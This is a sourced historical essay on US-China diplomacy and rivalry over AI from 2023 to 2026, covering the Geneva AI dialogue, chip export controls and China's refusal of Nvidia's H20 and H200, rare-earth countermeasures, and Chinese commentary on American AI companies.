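Xi and Biden agreed to hold government talks on AI when they met at Woodside on 15 November 2023, though Xi also accused Washington of containment at the meeting. Xi also named AI as one of the fields in which the two countries' common interests had grown. In 2024 each government supported the other's resolution on AI at the UN General Assembly. The American resolution, in March, was on safe and trustworthy systems, and the Chinese one, in July, was on help for developing countries.

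In *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a Los Angeles Times story, Sullivan said that Xi and Wang Yi had seemed convinced in private that AI required some form of cooperation, though they felt much less urgency than the Americans did. This is one participant's recollection, but Sullivan had no obvious reason to flatter the Chinese leaders, and their later conduct fits his account.

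### Geneva, 14 May 2024

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva. Beforehand, American officials tried to limit the talks to the dangers of AI and refused to discuss their own efforts to keep the technology from China. One told Radio Free Asia that the aim was to discuss risk and safety, especially in advanced systems (*US, Chinese officials head to Geneva for AI talks*). Another ruled out joint research and said that "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation" (Martina and Hunnicutt, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*).

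Americans often blame the outcome on mismatched delegations. Singer writes in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation* (2026) that Washington sent technical experts to talk about extreme risks, while Beijing sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander give much the same account in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), and add that the meeting focused on military applications, which neither government mentioned in its public summary.

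The official lists make the contrast look less sharp. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council, who had helped design the chip controls, and Seth Center of the State Department led the American side, with colleagues from the Commerce Department, which administers the controls. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. But according to the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks on AI* (2024), his delegation also included the science and industry ministries, the planning agency and the Cyberspace Administration, which approves Chinese AI models before their release. The right agencies took part, so the mismatch probably lay in which officials they sent and what their leaders had told them to achieve.

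Each government published its own readout, or official summary. China's appeared on a foreign ministry social media account, and Geopolitechs' *China's readout* provides a translation.

| Subject | American readout | Chinese readout |
|---|---|---|
| The discussion | "candid and constructive" | in-depth, professional and constructive |
| What AI should be | "safe, secure, and trustworthy" | "beneficial, safe, and fair" |
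| International rules | A global consensus on safe and trustworthy AI | A framework in which the United Nations takes the lead |
| Complaint | Misuse of AI, "including by the PRC" | American "restrictions and pressure" on AI |
| What comes next | Open lines of communication | Carrying out what the presidents agreed in San Francisco |

China uses the word "fair" in its argument about export controls, since Beijing considers it unfair to deny a country the means to develop AI. Keaten and Chan (2024), in *In first AI dialogue, U.S. cites ‘misuse’ of AI by China*, note that a leading role for the United Nations could sideline the United States. Neither side announced a date for a second meeting.

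Chinese state media differed in their assessments of the talks. Experts quoted in the China Daily article *Talks open window for cooperation* (Xu and Yang, 2024) considered them a promising start. Global Times called it an "unrealistic fantasy" for Washington to expect Beijing to "dance to the tune" of the United States in a dialogue while suppressing China. It also mentioned a report that the US Commerce Department was considering limits on exporting closed AI models such as ChatGPT.

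### Whether runaway AI was only an American worry

Four people who attended the Geneva talks told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls. Sullivan thought the indifference was genuine. China's government wanted to spread AI through its economy and was less preoccupied with AGI, so loss of control seemed remote. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was also in Geneva, doubted that the Chinese were as uninterested in AGI, or as ignorant of its risks, as they claimed.

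In *US-China perspectives on extreme AI risks and global governance*, Wasil and Durgin (2024) compiled public statements about the most dangerous forms of AI by American and Chinese officials, leading academics and company experts. To find the Chinese statements, they first searched for 通用人工智能, the usual term for AGI, and then for terms they found in the results, such as those for "existential risk" and "alignment". Durgin translated the statements that had no English version.

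The collection includes Chinese experts who described the same dangers as their American counterparts. Computer scientists at Peking University wrote that an intelligence explosion, in which AI improves itself faster and faster, would by default end in catastrophe. Fang Binxing, best known as an architect of China's internet censorship, warned that machines might come to defend a "right to survive" against humans. In 2024, an official standards committee told AI providers to be cautious with any model able to deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. The committee was equally concerned with content that might incite people to overthrow the socialist system, a worry with no American equivalent in the collection.

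Chinese scientists also expressed such views to foreigners. At the International Dialogues on AI Safety, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University joined Western scientists such as Yoshua Bengio in calling for red lines that would require the immediate shutdown of an AI system. In the week of the Geneva talks, American and Chinese experts with government ties met unofficially in Thailand. DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* (2024) described the meeting as a deeper exchange.

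Wasil and Durgin's collection cannot show how common these fears were, because they looked only for statements that acknowledged extreme risks, used their own judgment to choose among them, and had no access to private discussions. They describe the Chinese scholars who worried about human extinction as an influential minority. A professor's paper is also weaker evidence of government policy than an official standard. But their examples show that Chinese officials could have found well-informed people to send to Geneva if they had wanted a technical conversation.

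### The Party's July 2024 decision

Two months after the Geneva talks, the Communist Party's Third Plenum called for a system of oversight to ensure AI safety. Party leaders had begun drafting the plenum's decision in late 2023, so the talks did not prompt it, although they could have influenced the clause on AI safety. The leaders did not present that clause as a response to Washington.

In the same decision, China's leadership demanded supply chains under the country's own control and listed integrated circuits first among the industries that needed stronger support. It also called for better legal tools against foreign sanctions and "long-arm jurisdiction". The chip controls gave it an obvious reason for these demands, although the demands dated from 2018 or earlier. The leadership thought it could catch up in chips and supervise AI more closely at the same time.

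### The statement on nuclear weapons

On 16 November 2024, at their last meeting, in Lima, Biden and Xi affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Since before the Geneva talks, the State Department had been pressing China and Russia to match an American declaration to that effect.

A government could honour the statement and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or to advise the people who decide whether to use nuclear weapons, so the statement was narrower than the agreement to keep AI out of nuclear command and control that the Los Angeles Times story describes. MacCarthy and Schonander add that neither country made its restraint depend on the other's. Each had its own reasons to keep humans in charge, and diplomats negotiated only when and how to say so. Compliance is also hard to check.

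The statement was nevertheless the two presidents' first joint public commitment on military AI. Sullivan called it "a breaking of the seal". Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026), by Yao Xu and colleagues, treats it as an important consensus to build on. But three days after the statement, a commission that advises Congress published its proposal for an AI "Manhattan Project", and the second revision of the chip controls followed within two weeks of that.

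### Whether Beijing tied safety talks to chips

Chinese diplomats raised export controls in Geneva, as their own ministry said. China-US Focus reported in June 2024 that they had tried to get the American limits reversed. According to Sullivan, Chinese officials regarded any American proposal to restrict a capability "as being a trap". Singer writes that a "chips for safety" deal, in which Washington would ease the controls in return for stronger Chinese safety measures, was rejected in 2024, but does not say who proposed it or on what terms. Most of the evidence about the closed sessions comes from Americans, some of whom had a policy to defend.

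Beijing complained about the chip controls, but it never announced that AI talks depended on lifting them. By contrast, in August 2022 it suspended climate talks and several military channels after Nancy Pelosi, the speaker of the House of Representatives, visited Taiwan. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control and publicly blamed American weapons sales to Taiwan. The chip controls were still in place when Xi accepted the nuclear statement that November, so Beijing evidently did not demand chips in exchange for every commitment on AI.

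China may have withheld the more technical cooperation that Washington wanted. The two sides held no second round in Biden's remaining eight months, and it is unclear from the public record whether the chip controls were the reason. Soon after the Geneva talks, RSIS (2024), a school of international studies in Singapore, had warned that nobody could fully separate AI talks from the rest of the relationship. The American side bears some responsibility for the lack of talks after January 2025. Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump team to continue the dialogue and found little interest. Yao and colleagues also date the failure to hold the planned second round to Trump's return. The governments did not agree to resume talks until May 2026.

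Chinese scholars have since drawn different lessons about the link between export controls and safety talks. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, wants both governments to avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a dialogue, so that specialists can work on shared dangers while the rivalry continues. Xiao also faults Beijing for not publishing a clear agenda of its own. Yao and colleagues expected the renewed talks to go through trade negotiators and to cover both export controls and the governance of AI models, two subjects that Washington had tried to keep apart in Geneva.

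## 2025: DeepSeek, the Politburo's call for self-reliance and the refusal of American chips

### DeepSeek and the case against containment

On 20 January 2025, the day Donald Trump returned to the presidency, a small Hangzhou laboratory called DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that works through a problem in steps before answering. R1 performed about as well as OpenAI's o1 models, according to Zhuang and Zhang's *What does rise of AI firm DeepSeek mean for US-China tech war*. A week later, DeepSeek's app had overtaken ChatGPT as the most downloaded free iPhone app in the United States. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* recounts that Nvidia lost more than $600 billion in market value in one day.

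People in China's AI industry had rarely mentioned DeepSeek before December 2024, and the company had taken no outside funding. Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) collected the Chinese reactions in *DeepSeek*. China Daily called it historic that a Chinese model had surpassed ChatGPT in the United States. Feng Ji, the founder of a well-known video game studio, said the achievement would shape China's "national destiny".

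Officials soon used DeepSeek as an argument against export controls. At a press conference on 7 March, Foreign Minister Wang Yi placed the company in a line of Chinese achievements that began with the atomic bomb, which China had built after the Soviet Union withdrew its help. "Where there is blockade, there is breakthrough," he said, as quoted in Newsgd's *Wang Yi on scientific and technological innovation* (2025). He also mocked the Biden administration's slogan, saying that "high fences and small yards" could not suppress innovation, according to Mo's *No blockade, suppression strong enough to stop Chinese innovation, Wang says* (2025). Global Times' *What US should grasp from DeepSeek’s technological leap* argued that innovation "does not solely rely on high-end hardware", because better algorithms and open-source software can make up for weaker chips.

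DeepSeek's success was weaker evidence against the controls than these speakers suggested, because the company had trained its models on American chips. Chinese industry insiders estimated that it owned about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips and perhaps 3,000 H800s, all bought before Washington banned their sale. R1 therefore showed how much Chinese engineers could do with such chips, but not how they would manage without them.

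China's leaders did not get the idea of self-reliance from DeepSeek. On the day R1 was released, Xi called for "high-level technological self-reliance" in a speech to members of China's non-communist parties and other groups, the South China Morning Post reported. The leadership had noticed the company, though. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* describes Liang sitting with much older academics and officials at a government policy symposium that month.

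### "No company has enough"

On 26 January, the venture capital firm Shixiang gathered dozens of Chinese AI researchers and investors for a closed-door discussion of DeepSeek. A summary later appeared on WeChat, and Schneider and colleagues translated it. It was much less triumphant than the press coverage. The participants thought R1 would make everyone work on efficiency in the short run, but they expected demand for computing power to remain strong in the long run and agreed that "no company has enough".

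The participants distinguished followers from explorers. They reasoned that a laboratory copying a proven method needs about a tenth of the computing power the inventor needed, because it does not have to repeat the failed experiments. DeepSeek had been a follower, since OpenAI had already shown that reasoning models worked. A Chinese company trying to discover the next method would need far more chips. The participants thought DeepSeek itself might do better with 100,000 or 200,000 of them.

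Yet the investors and researchers did not think containment was working. They estimated that China was three to nine months behind the United States, while outsiders had assumed two years. They also observed that when Chinese firms break through in a field America has closed to them, the field tends to become highly competitive. So they could believe both that the controls had failed to stop China and that a shortage of chips still held it back. They were comparing notes and had less reason than a newspaper to flatter the government, although the organizers must have known that the published summary would pass through Chinese censorship.

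Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, was more confident. According to heise's *China*, he thought China was moving away from its "lack of core and soul", an old metaphor for having no chips or operating systems of its own. But Huawei sells the Chinese substitute for Nvidia's chips. MERICS's *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence* reports that DeepSeek had considered Huawei's best AI chip at the time, the Ascend 910C, inadequate for training models.

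### State media and the "China AI threat"

The Global Times opinion piece *US ‘China AI threat’ narrative is a recycled tech containment strategy* (27 March 2025) is a good example of how state media wrote about American policy that spring. The day before, Washington had added 80 companies to its export control list, more than 50 of them based in China. It alleged that they had sought supercomputing, AI and quantum technology for military purposes. American intelligence agencies had also just said that China wanted to displace the United States as the leading AI power by 2030.

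Global Times attributed all this to one rule in Washington, "China must not lead". It said American politicians call China a threat whenever it comes close to overtaking the United States in an industry, and then suppress that industry, as they had with electric cars. Lü Xiang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences told the newspaper that Washington was in "a state of panic" and that blockades would force Chinese companies to speed up their own research.

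Global Times did not discuss whether any of the listed companies had worked for the Chinese military, which was the stated reason for listing them. It treated the warning about 2030 as scaremongering, although China's 2017 plan had set that year as the target for becoming the world's main centre of AI innovation. It also argued that technological blockades always fail and that they are the "real threat" to progress in AI. Both claims could be true if the controls harm everyone without being decisive, but the newspaper did not explain this.

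The piece also dates from a time when the main Chinese grievance was exclusion from American technology. Within five months, Chinese officials were discouraging companies from buying the chips Washington was willing to sell.

### The Politburo session of 25 April 2025

Xi began his speech to the Politburo's study session on AI by saying that China's overall strength in AI had made a "comprehensive and systematic leap", but that there were still "shortcomings and weaknesses" in basic theory and core technologies. The second remark appears in the Chinese text and in CSIS's *At the 20th collective study session of the CCP Politburo* (2025). CSET's translation omits it but keeps Xi's next instruction, to face up to the gap. Three months after R1, then, Xi did not think DeepSeek had solved the problem of dependence.

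Xi wanted the country to concentrate on "high-end microchips and foundational software" and to build hardware and software that would work together under Chinese control. MERICS, a German research institute on China, explains that the two have to go together because developers have written most AI models with CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. Moving to another company's chips is therefore expensive, even when those chips are fast. Huawei's chips often crashed, and its alternative to CUDA was less mature.

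Xi invoked the new whole-national system of state-led mobilization. But he also said that companies should lead innovation, and most of the tools he listed were familiar, such as tax policy, intellectual property rights and government procurement. The state spends most heavily on chips. According to MERICS, its main semiconductor fund, often called the Big Fund, raised 139 billion yuan in a first phase that began in 2014, 204 billion in a second, and 340 billion in a third announced in 2024. The fund predates all the American measures in this history, though its largest phase came after the October 2022 controls. Companies that build AI models get less direct help. Some local governments give start-ups vouchers for 20 to 50 percent of their computing costs.

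In the passage on risk, Xi called for faster work on laws, ethical rules and emergency systems. He ended with international governance, describing AI as a potential "international public good". He said China would help developing countries build their own capabilities and wanted governments to agree early on global rules and technical standards, and he made none of this conditional on American chips.

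### What specialists made of it

Contributors to DigiChina's forum disagreed about the motive for Xi's speech and also about whether China had joined a race to AGI. Paul Triolo thought it had joined a race of some kind, summing up the leaders' attitude as "game on for AI supremacy". He argued that they saw falling behind in AI as an existential threat and believed Washington wanted AGI to gain a decisive advantage over China. Kristy Loke thought China's leaders saw a competition that the country could win by using AI throughout its economy. Loke pointed out that after ChatGPT appeared, Beijing had improved access to data and computing power across the country instead of concentrating resources on a few AGI champions.

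Johanna Costigan of the Paulson Institute took a position between theirs. She expected Beijing to support whatever people ended up calling AGI, as long as it was economically useful and had basic safety mechanisms.

The official text fits Loke's interpretation better. As Helen Toner noted, it mentions neither AGI nor large language models, and the guest lecturer, Zheng Nanning, was a specialist in computer vision. Triolo relied more on context, including an American plan to control where in the world companies could build advanced AI. Translation also affects the interpretation. Xi wanted China to 赢得优势, which CSET translated as "win superiority". That sounds much more like a bid for supremacy than CSIS's translation, "gain an advantage". The State Council's "AI Plus" plan, published in August 2025, also supports Loke's interpretation, because it aimed to spread AI through industry, consumer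 products and public services.

The contributors also disagreed about how much Xi's warning on risk would change. Scott Singer considered it Xi's most direct acknowledgment of AI safety concerns so far and expected regulation to follow soon. Singer also traced the phrase "global public good" to a statement that Chinese and Western scientists had issued in Venice in 2024, and took this as a sign that such exchanges were influencing policy. He may be right, but Chinese diplomats had long used the term "public goods" for other projects, such as the Belt and Road infrastructure programme.

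Gabriel Wagner and Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organization, were more cautious. In their view, Xi's speech "amplifies rather than redirects" China's approach. They noted that China's 2021 ethics guidelines and its February 2025 national emergency plan already contained similar mechanisms, and that technical standards bodies already had detailed schedules. Xi had not named any particular danger, so they thought it plausible but unconfirmed that the Politburo had discussed the most extreme ones.

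### The H20 chip: from ban to licence to refusal

Sixteen days before the session, Washington had in effect banned the H20, the best AI chip that Nvidia could still sell in China. Nvidia had designed it in late 2023 to comply with the revised American controls. The H20 had too little computing power to train large models well, but its memory made it well suited to inference, which means running a model after it has been trained. Nvidia sold more than a million H20s in China in 2024, according to MERICS, while Huawei sold only 200,000 AI chips.

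On 9 April 2025, the Commerce Department told Nvidia it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. The same day, the United States raised its tariffs on Chinese goods to 125 percent. China had put seven rare earths under export control a few days earlier.

In May, the Commerce Department also tried to reduce demand for Chinese chips. It announced that using Huawei's Ascend chips anywhere in the world would violate American export rules, then softened its press release. Cui Fan, a trade scholar in Beijing who advises the commerce ministry, took this as proof that Washington wanted to limit the market for Chinese AI as well as its access to supplies. Geopolitechs' *Chinese Top Trade Expert* is a translation of Cui's account of the year.

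The two governments met in London on 9 and 10 June. The South China Morning Post reported that American officials had indicated they would lift their newest restrictions, including one on chip-design software, if China released more rare earths. Cui thinks this was probably the first time the United States had responded to China's complaints about export controls in a negotiation. In Geneva a year earlier, American officials had ruled out such a discussion. Chinese negotiators could reasonably conclude that withholding rare earths had achieved more than their complaint to the WTO.

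Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, met Trump on 10 July, and four days later the company announced that the government would license the H20 after all. Rhodium Group's *Back to the Future* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that the aim was to get Chinese developers "addicted to the American AI stack", meaning the chips and the software that runs on them. Lutnick also presented the licences as part of a bargain over rare earth magnets, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had told the Senate there would be no such bargain.

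The administration argued that Huawei would take over the Chinese market if Nvidia stayed out. Rhodium, a research firm, doubted that the plan could work after three years of controls, because China's leaders did not want their security to depend on their main rival. It also objected that if Washington allowed better chips into China whenever Chinese chips improved, Beijing would gain twice by supporting Huawei, first from Huawei's chips and then from Nvidia's.

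On 31 July, the Cyberspace Administration of China summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor" that would let outsiders track it or shut it down. Nvidia denied it. On 10 August, Yuyuan Tantian, the state broadcaster's social media account, told readers that the H20 was not green, advanced or safe, and that they could choose not to buy it. Officials discouraged companies from ordering the chip, and the Financial Times reported that this was partly because some Chinese leaders had found Lutnick's remarks insulting. In September, the Cyberspace Administration told large technology companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, the RTX Pro 6000D.

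The security concern had some basis. In May, members of Congress had introduced the Chip Security Act, which would make exported chips traceable. Cui says it would also have required a remote shutdown feature, while Rhodium mentions only checks on a chip's location. But these were proposals for future chips, and Chinese officials published no evidence of a backdoor in the H20. Cui also writes that in July and August the government began to put more weight on protecting Chinese chipmakers from American competition. Beijing was thus using a security inquiry partly to protect an industry, which is what it accuses Washington of doing when it speaks of overstretching national security.

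American politicians gave Beijing further reasons for suspicion. In August, the Financial Times reported that Nvidia had agreed to pay the US government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. Later that month John Moolenaar, a Republican congressman, proposed in a letter that the United States sell China only chips slightly better than the best Chinese ones, and keep China's total computing capacity below 10 percent of America's. Cui concluded that the purpose was to keep China dependent. Moolenaar's proposal was not government policy, but Lutnick had publicly described the H20 licences in similar terms.

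### The H200 and where sales stand

The same pattern recurred with Nvidia's H200, a better chip that, unlike the H20, is well suited to training models. After meeting Xi in the autumn of 2025, Trump said he would allow H200 sales to approved Chinese customers, and in January 2026 Washington began considering applications case by case. The chips, made in Taiwan, had to pass through the United States first, where the government collected a 25 percent tariff.

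In January, Beijing instructed customs agents to stop H200 imports, and officials told companies not to buy the chip unless they had to, according to Eye on China's *Where Are They Now*. On 22 April, Lutnick said Nvidia had sold no H200s in China because the central government "has not let them buy the chips". Washington later approved ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress there had been only "minimal exports", as quoted in AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026).

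Chinese officials then began to ration the H200. In July, they reportedly told several companies that they could buy limited numbers for training but should use Chinese chips for inference where possible. The total might come to fewer than 200,000. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) described the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company's American allowance was reportedly up to 100,000 chips, most of which had to stay outside the mainland.

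The division between training and inference suggests that Beijing was weighing the needs of its AI laboratories against those of its chipmakers. No Chinese chip could yet match the H200 for training, so a complete ban would have slowed the country's best laboratories. Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers could supply chips for inference, and those orders would help them grow.

Chinese companies wanted more chips than the government allowed. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026) reports that about 600,000 H200s were being held in Hong Kong in early November 2026, pending permission to enter the mainland. Several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. On the unofficial market, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan, about three times the price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had also ordered more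 than 3 million of a less powerful Nvidia graphics card. Companies willing to pay triple for a server evidently still considered Nvidia's chips essential, although a Global Times headline in March had quoted an analyst who thought they had gone from "essential" to "optional" for China. Even so, China's dependence on foreign chips has fallen. Eye on China puts the country's self-sufficiency in AI chips at 41 percent in 2025, up from less than 10 percent in 2020.

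On 17 November 2026, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, announced that the company had stopped shipping H200s and related chips to China. It had sold $2.4 billion worth there in the quarter that ended on 25 October. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that Kress did not explain the decision or say whether it was permanent. As of late November, Washington had approved ten Chinese buyers, but Beijing had admitted only a small share of the chips.

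Asked about Nvidia's decision to stop supplying H200 chips to China, foreign ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that China had already stated its position many times, according to Yicai's *英伟达停止向中国供应H200芯片，外交部回应* (2026). Six days earlier, his colleague Mao Ning had been asked about claims that a Chinese university had obtained H200s despite the American controls. Mao said she was not aware of the case and objected to Washington's "overstretching of the concept of national security", according to Global Times' *China opposes US overstretching national security concept, unjustified suppression of Chinese institutions* (2026). Neither spokesperson mentioned that Beijing had itself been holding back H200s.

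### The subsidiaries rule and China's rare-earth controls

The largest clash of 2025 was over companies' ownership. On 29 September, the Commerce Department extended its restrictions to any company at least half owned by organizations on the Entity List or a similar list of military users. The rule was meant to stop listed companies from buying through subsidiaries. The restrictions had covered a little over 1,100 organizations in mainland China, and Cui estimated that the new rule would cover many thousands.

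China's commerce ministry called the rule "extremely malicious". The next day, the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned Dutch chipmaker. Cui blamed this on the rule and American pressure, while the Dutch government cited bad management at the company.

On 9 October, the commerce ministry answered with export controls on rare earths, batteries and other materials. For the first time, China claimed authority over sales between foreign countries. A company anywhere in the world would need a Chinese licence to export certain products if controlled Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry adopted its own 50 percent ownership rule. It would decide case by case on exports meant for making logic chips of 14 nanometres or below, or for developing AI with potential military uses. The United States had set almost the same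 threshold for logic chips in 2022.

Cui defended the measures as reciprocity. The United States had long regulated foreign goods made with American technology, and since October 2022 it had claimed authority over some advanced chip goods bound for China if they contained any controlled American content. Cui also argued that China was more restrained. Its control list had about 900 items, compared with more than 3,000 on the American list, and its list of restricted buyers had only 82 organizations.

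These counts are a poor measure of how much harm each side could do. China refines most of the world's rare earths, so even a short list could disrupt factories everywhere. Rush Doshi, a former Biden administration official, argued that China had escalated, because an equivalent American rule would require a licence for every sale, anywhere in the world, of any chip made with American technology. Cui replied that China could instead copy the American practice of sorting countries by risk and refusing nearly all exports to the highest-risk group, which Washington would be unlikely to prefer.

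An American official complained that China could not have written such complicated rules in two weeks and must have been looking for an excuse. Cui partly agreed. In 2019 the party had called for laws that would apply abroad, the 2020 export control law had provided a basis, and regulations from December 2024 had given the commerce ministry the specific power it used. The American rule of September 2025 may therefore explain when Beijing acted, but the earlier cases of ZTE and Huawei better explain why it had the legal means ready.

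### The autumn truce

Trump responded by threatening an additional 100 percent tariff on Chinese goods. He and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October and agreed to de-escalate. Each side suspended measures for a year, Washington its subsidiaries rule and China its controls of 9 October. China also paused its December 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

The truce left the main measures in place. China kept the licensing system for seven rare earths that it had introduced in April, and the United States kept its controls on advanced chips and chipmaking tools. But Washington had justified the subsidiaries rule on national security grounds and then suspended it within six weeks as part of a trade deal. Chinese officials who regarded the security argument as a pretext now had a good example. They also had evidence that China's control of rare earths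 could protect its companies, which made Beijing less likely to give up that control.

According to the Chinese account of the meeting, Xi also said the two countries could work together on AI and on other matters such as telephone fraud and infectious diseases.

### The governance documents of 2025

During these disputes, China issued a series of documents on the governance of AI. In March, regulators ordered companies to label AI-generated text, images, sound and video, starting in September. The rule dealt with domestic fraud and misinformation and had no obvious connection with Washington.

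The Global AI Governance Action Plan was aimed at a foreign audience. Premier Li Qiang presented it on 26 July at the World AI Conference in Shanghai, three days after the Trump administration published its own AI plan, "Winning the Race". China proposed cooperation on safety standards, open-source technology and help for developing countries, and Li suggested founding a world organization for AI cooperation. He also named a shortage of chips as one obstacle to progress. Despite the shortage, China began to turn some chips away five days later, when the Cyberspace Administration summoned Nvidia over the H20.

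In September, an official standards committee and its partners published a second version of their framework for AI *anquan* (safety or security). They added preventing loss of control to its guiding principles and warned that AI could spread knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. American AI companies and safety researchers had similar worries, which suggests that the committee did not see AI only as a field of rivalry with the United States.

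In October, the Communist Party's Central Committee adopted proposals for the 2026 to 2030 five-year plan that called for "extraordinary measures" (超常规措施) to achieve decisive breakthroughs in integrated circuits, basic software and several other technologies. This comes close to the exceptional measures that securitization theorists look for, although the committee did not name the United States.

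On 28 October, two days before Trump and Xi met, China's legislature amended the Cybersecurity Law. The amendments took effect on 1 January 2026 and, as Lawfare notes, brought AI governance into a Chinese statute for the first time. In one article, legislators promised state support for AI research and computing infrastructure and called for stronger ethical rules, risk monitoring and safety supervision.

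## Late 2024 to spring 2026: American AI companies and the Pentagon in Chinese eyes

Governments imposed the chip and rare-earth controls. From late 2024, Chinese commentators also had to make sense of American AI companies, some of which lobbied for tighter controls, turned away Chinese-owned customers and sold their models to the US military.

### The AI "Manhattan Project"

On 19 November 2024, a US government commission called on Congress to fund an AI "Manhattan Project", a programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Washington Times (2024) reported that this was the top recommendation in the commission's annual report. But the commission could only advise, and it proposed no specific investments, according to *U.S. Government Commission Pushes Manhattan Project-Style AI Initiative* (Martina and Tong, 2024).

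China's foreign ministry does not appear to have responded to the proposal. An expert at the China Center for Information Industry Development, a research institute under the industry ministry, responded six weeks later in Global Times' *US Manhattan Project-style AI plan exposes its urge to maintain tech dominance* (2024). The article is milder than its headline. The expert thought Washington wanted to stay dominant, but also called the proposal a "call to action" for other countries, and concluded that a government should plan far ahead and concentrate people, materials and money on major projects.

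Western critics of the proposal had warned that an American crash programme might provoke China into starting its own, and the article gives that warning a little support. But Chinese leaders' talk of a new whole-national system shows that they had favoured concentrating resources in this way long before the commission met.

Song-Chun Zhu, who heads Peking University's AI institute and sits on the national political advisory body, did not want China to join a race on American terms. In an interview published eight days before DeepSeek released R1, Zhu argued that the United States had persuaded the world that nobody could build general AI without vast amounts of data, computing power and chips (Yuan (2025), in *Song-Chun Zhu*). In Zhu's view, that belief sent investment to American companies and made everyone else cautious, which widened the gap between them. Zhu wanted China to pursue "small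 data, big tasks" instead, meaning systems that learn from little data and can do many things.

Zhu's research follows that approach, so Zhu had a stake in the advice. CSET's translators rendered Zhu's term for AGI, 通用人工智能, as "general purpose AI" because Chinese writers usually mean by it a broadly capable system, not one that resembles human cognition. A Chinese scientist who talks about competing in this field may therefore have a different goal from the one the American commission had in mind.

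The comparison with the bomb returned in November 2025, when President Trump launched the Genesis Mission, a plan to combine the federal government's scientific data, supercomputers and automated laboratories for AI research. Li Yan directs research on technology and cyber security at an institute affiliated with the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence agency. In *America's Genesis Mission*, Li (2025) considered the plan a real effort to stay ahead of China, but wrote that calling it a new Manhattan Project was "little more than a political rallying point". Li argued that the Manhattan Project's scientists solved a defined set of physics and engineering problems in secret, whereas AI improves through constant changes to data, algorithms and hardware in many places at once, and becomes valuable by spreading through society. Li also doubted that Washington could sustain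 the mission while cutting research budgets, or persuade companies to share their data and intellectual property.

This argument also counts against China's own habit of concentrating resources through the state, which Li did not discuss. Li's confidence came partly from DeepSeek, whose success Li cited as evidence that progress does not depend only on computing power. Neither Li nor Zhu suggested that China needed a Manhattan Project of its own.

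### Essays from the companies

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay, *Situational Awareness*. He predicted that the US government would take over AGI development and urged laboratories to protect their secrets from Chinese spies. Chinese officials do not appear to have responded publicly to the essay.

Chinese readers responded much more to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called for stronger export controls in January 2025, soon after R1 appeared. He then discussed the controls, distillation and AI espionage in an interview (Schneider (2025), in *ChinaTalk*). Several WeChat accounts published full translations, although the interviewer had joked that Amodei's remarks about authoritarian government would keep the interview from going viral in China. Censors or the platform removed one translation that included those remarks,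 but others stayed online, as ChinaTalk's *China on Dario, DeepSeeking Truth, Ali + DeepSeek* reported.

Some commentators were pleased that Amodei now counted DeepSeek among the companies able to train leading models. Others saw a double standard, because he wanted to deny China chips while inviting its best researchers to work in America. One WeChat author agreed that AI safety mattered but warned against people who used it "as a shield to enforce technological hegemony".

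An investment blogger understood Amodei to believe that a larger American lead would give the United States more time to make its AI safe, and that holding China back therefore came before safety work. The blogger objected that this implicitly made China responsible for the danger. The criticism is partly fair, because a lead improves safety only if the leader uses the extra time for safety work, and export controls don't require American companies to do that. But Amodei could answer that without a lead they would have no extra time.

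On 14 May 2026, the month of Trump and Xi's Beijing summit, Anthropic made a fuller case in a policy paper that described two versions of 2028. In one, the United States led China by 12 to 24 months and set the rules for AI. In the other, the two countries were about equal, and China was gaining because it used AI more widely. To reach the first outcome, Anthropic recommended tighter chip controls, less Chinese access to American models, penalties for distillation, and more promotion of American AI abroad.

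Science and Technology Daily, the science ministry's newspaper, replied in June with *Anthropic's Push Against Chinese AI Is Driven by Anxiety* (2026). It called Anthropic's paper a lobbying document meant to belittle Chinese rivals, persuade Washington to restrain them and win customers abroad. Its main evidence was price. Generating 50 million tokens, the small pieces of text that models process, reportedly cost two to three times as much with Anthropic's models as with OpenAI's, and dozens of times as much as with DeepSeek's. The newspaper also noted that Anthropic had advertised for geopolitical analysts at salaries of up to $295,000.

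Anthropic stood to gain from restrictions on its competitors. But the newspaper explicitly set aside the merits of the proposals, so it never addressed whether Chinese laboratories depended on American chips and models as much as Anthropic claimed. It also complained that Anthropic had not called for dialogue between the two countries, which suggests that Chinese officials thought American AI companies had something useful to say about cooperation.

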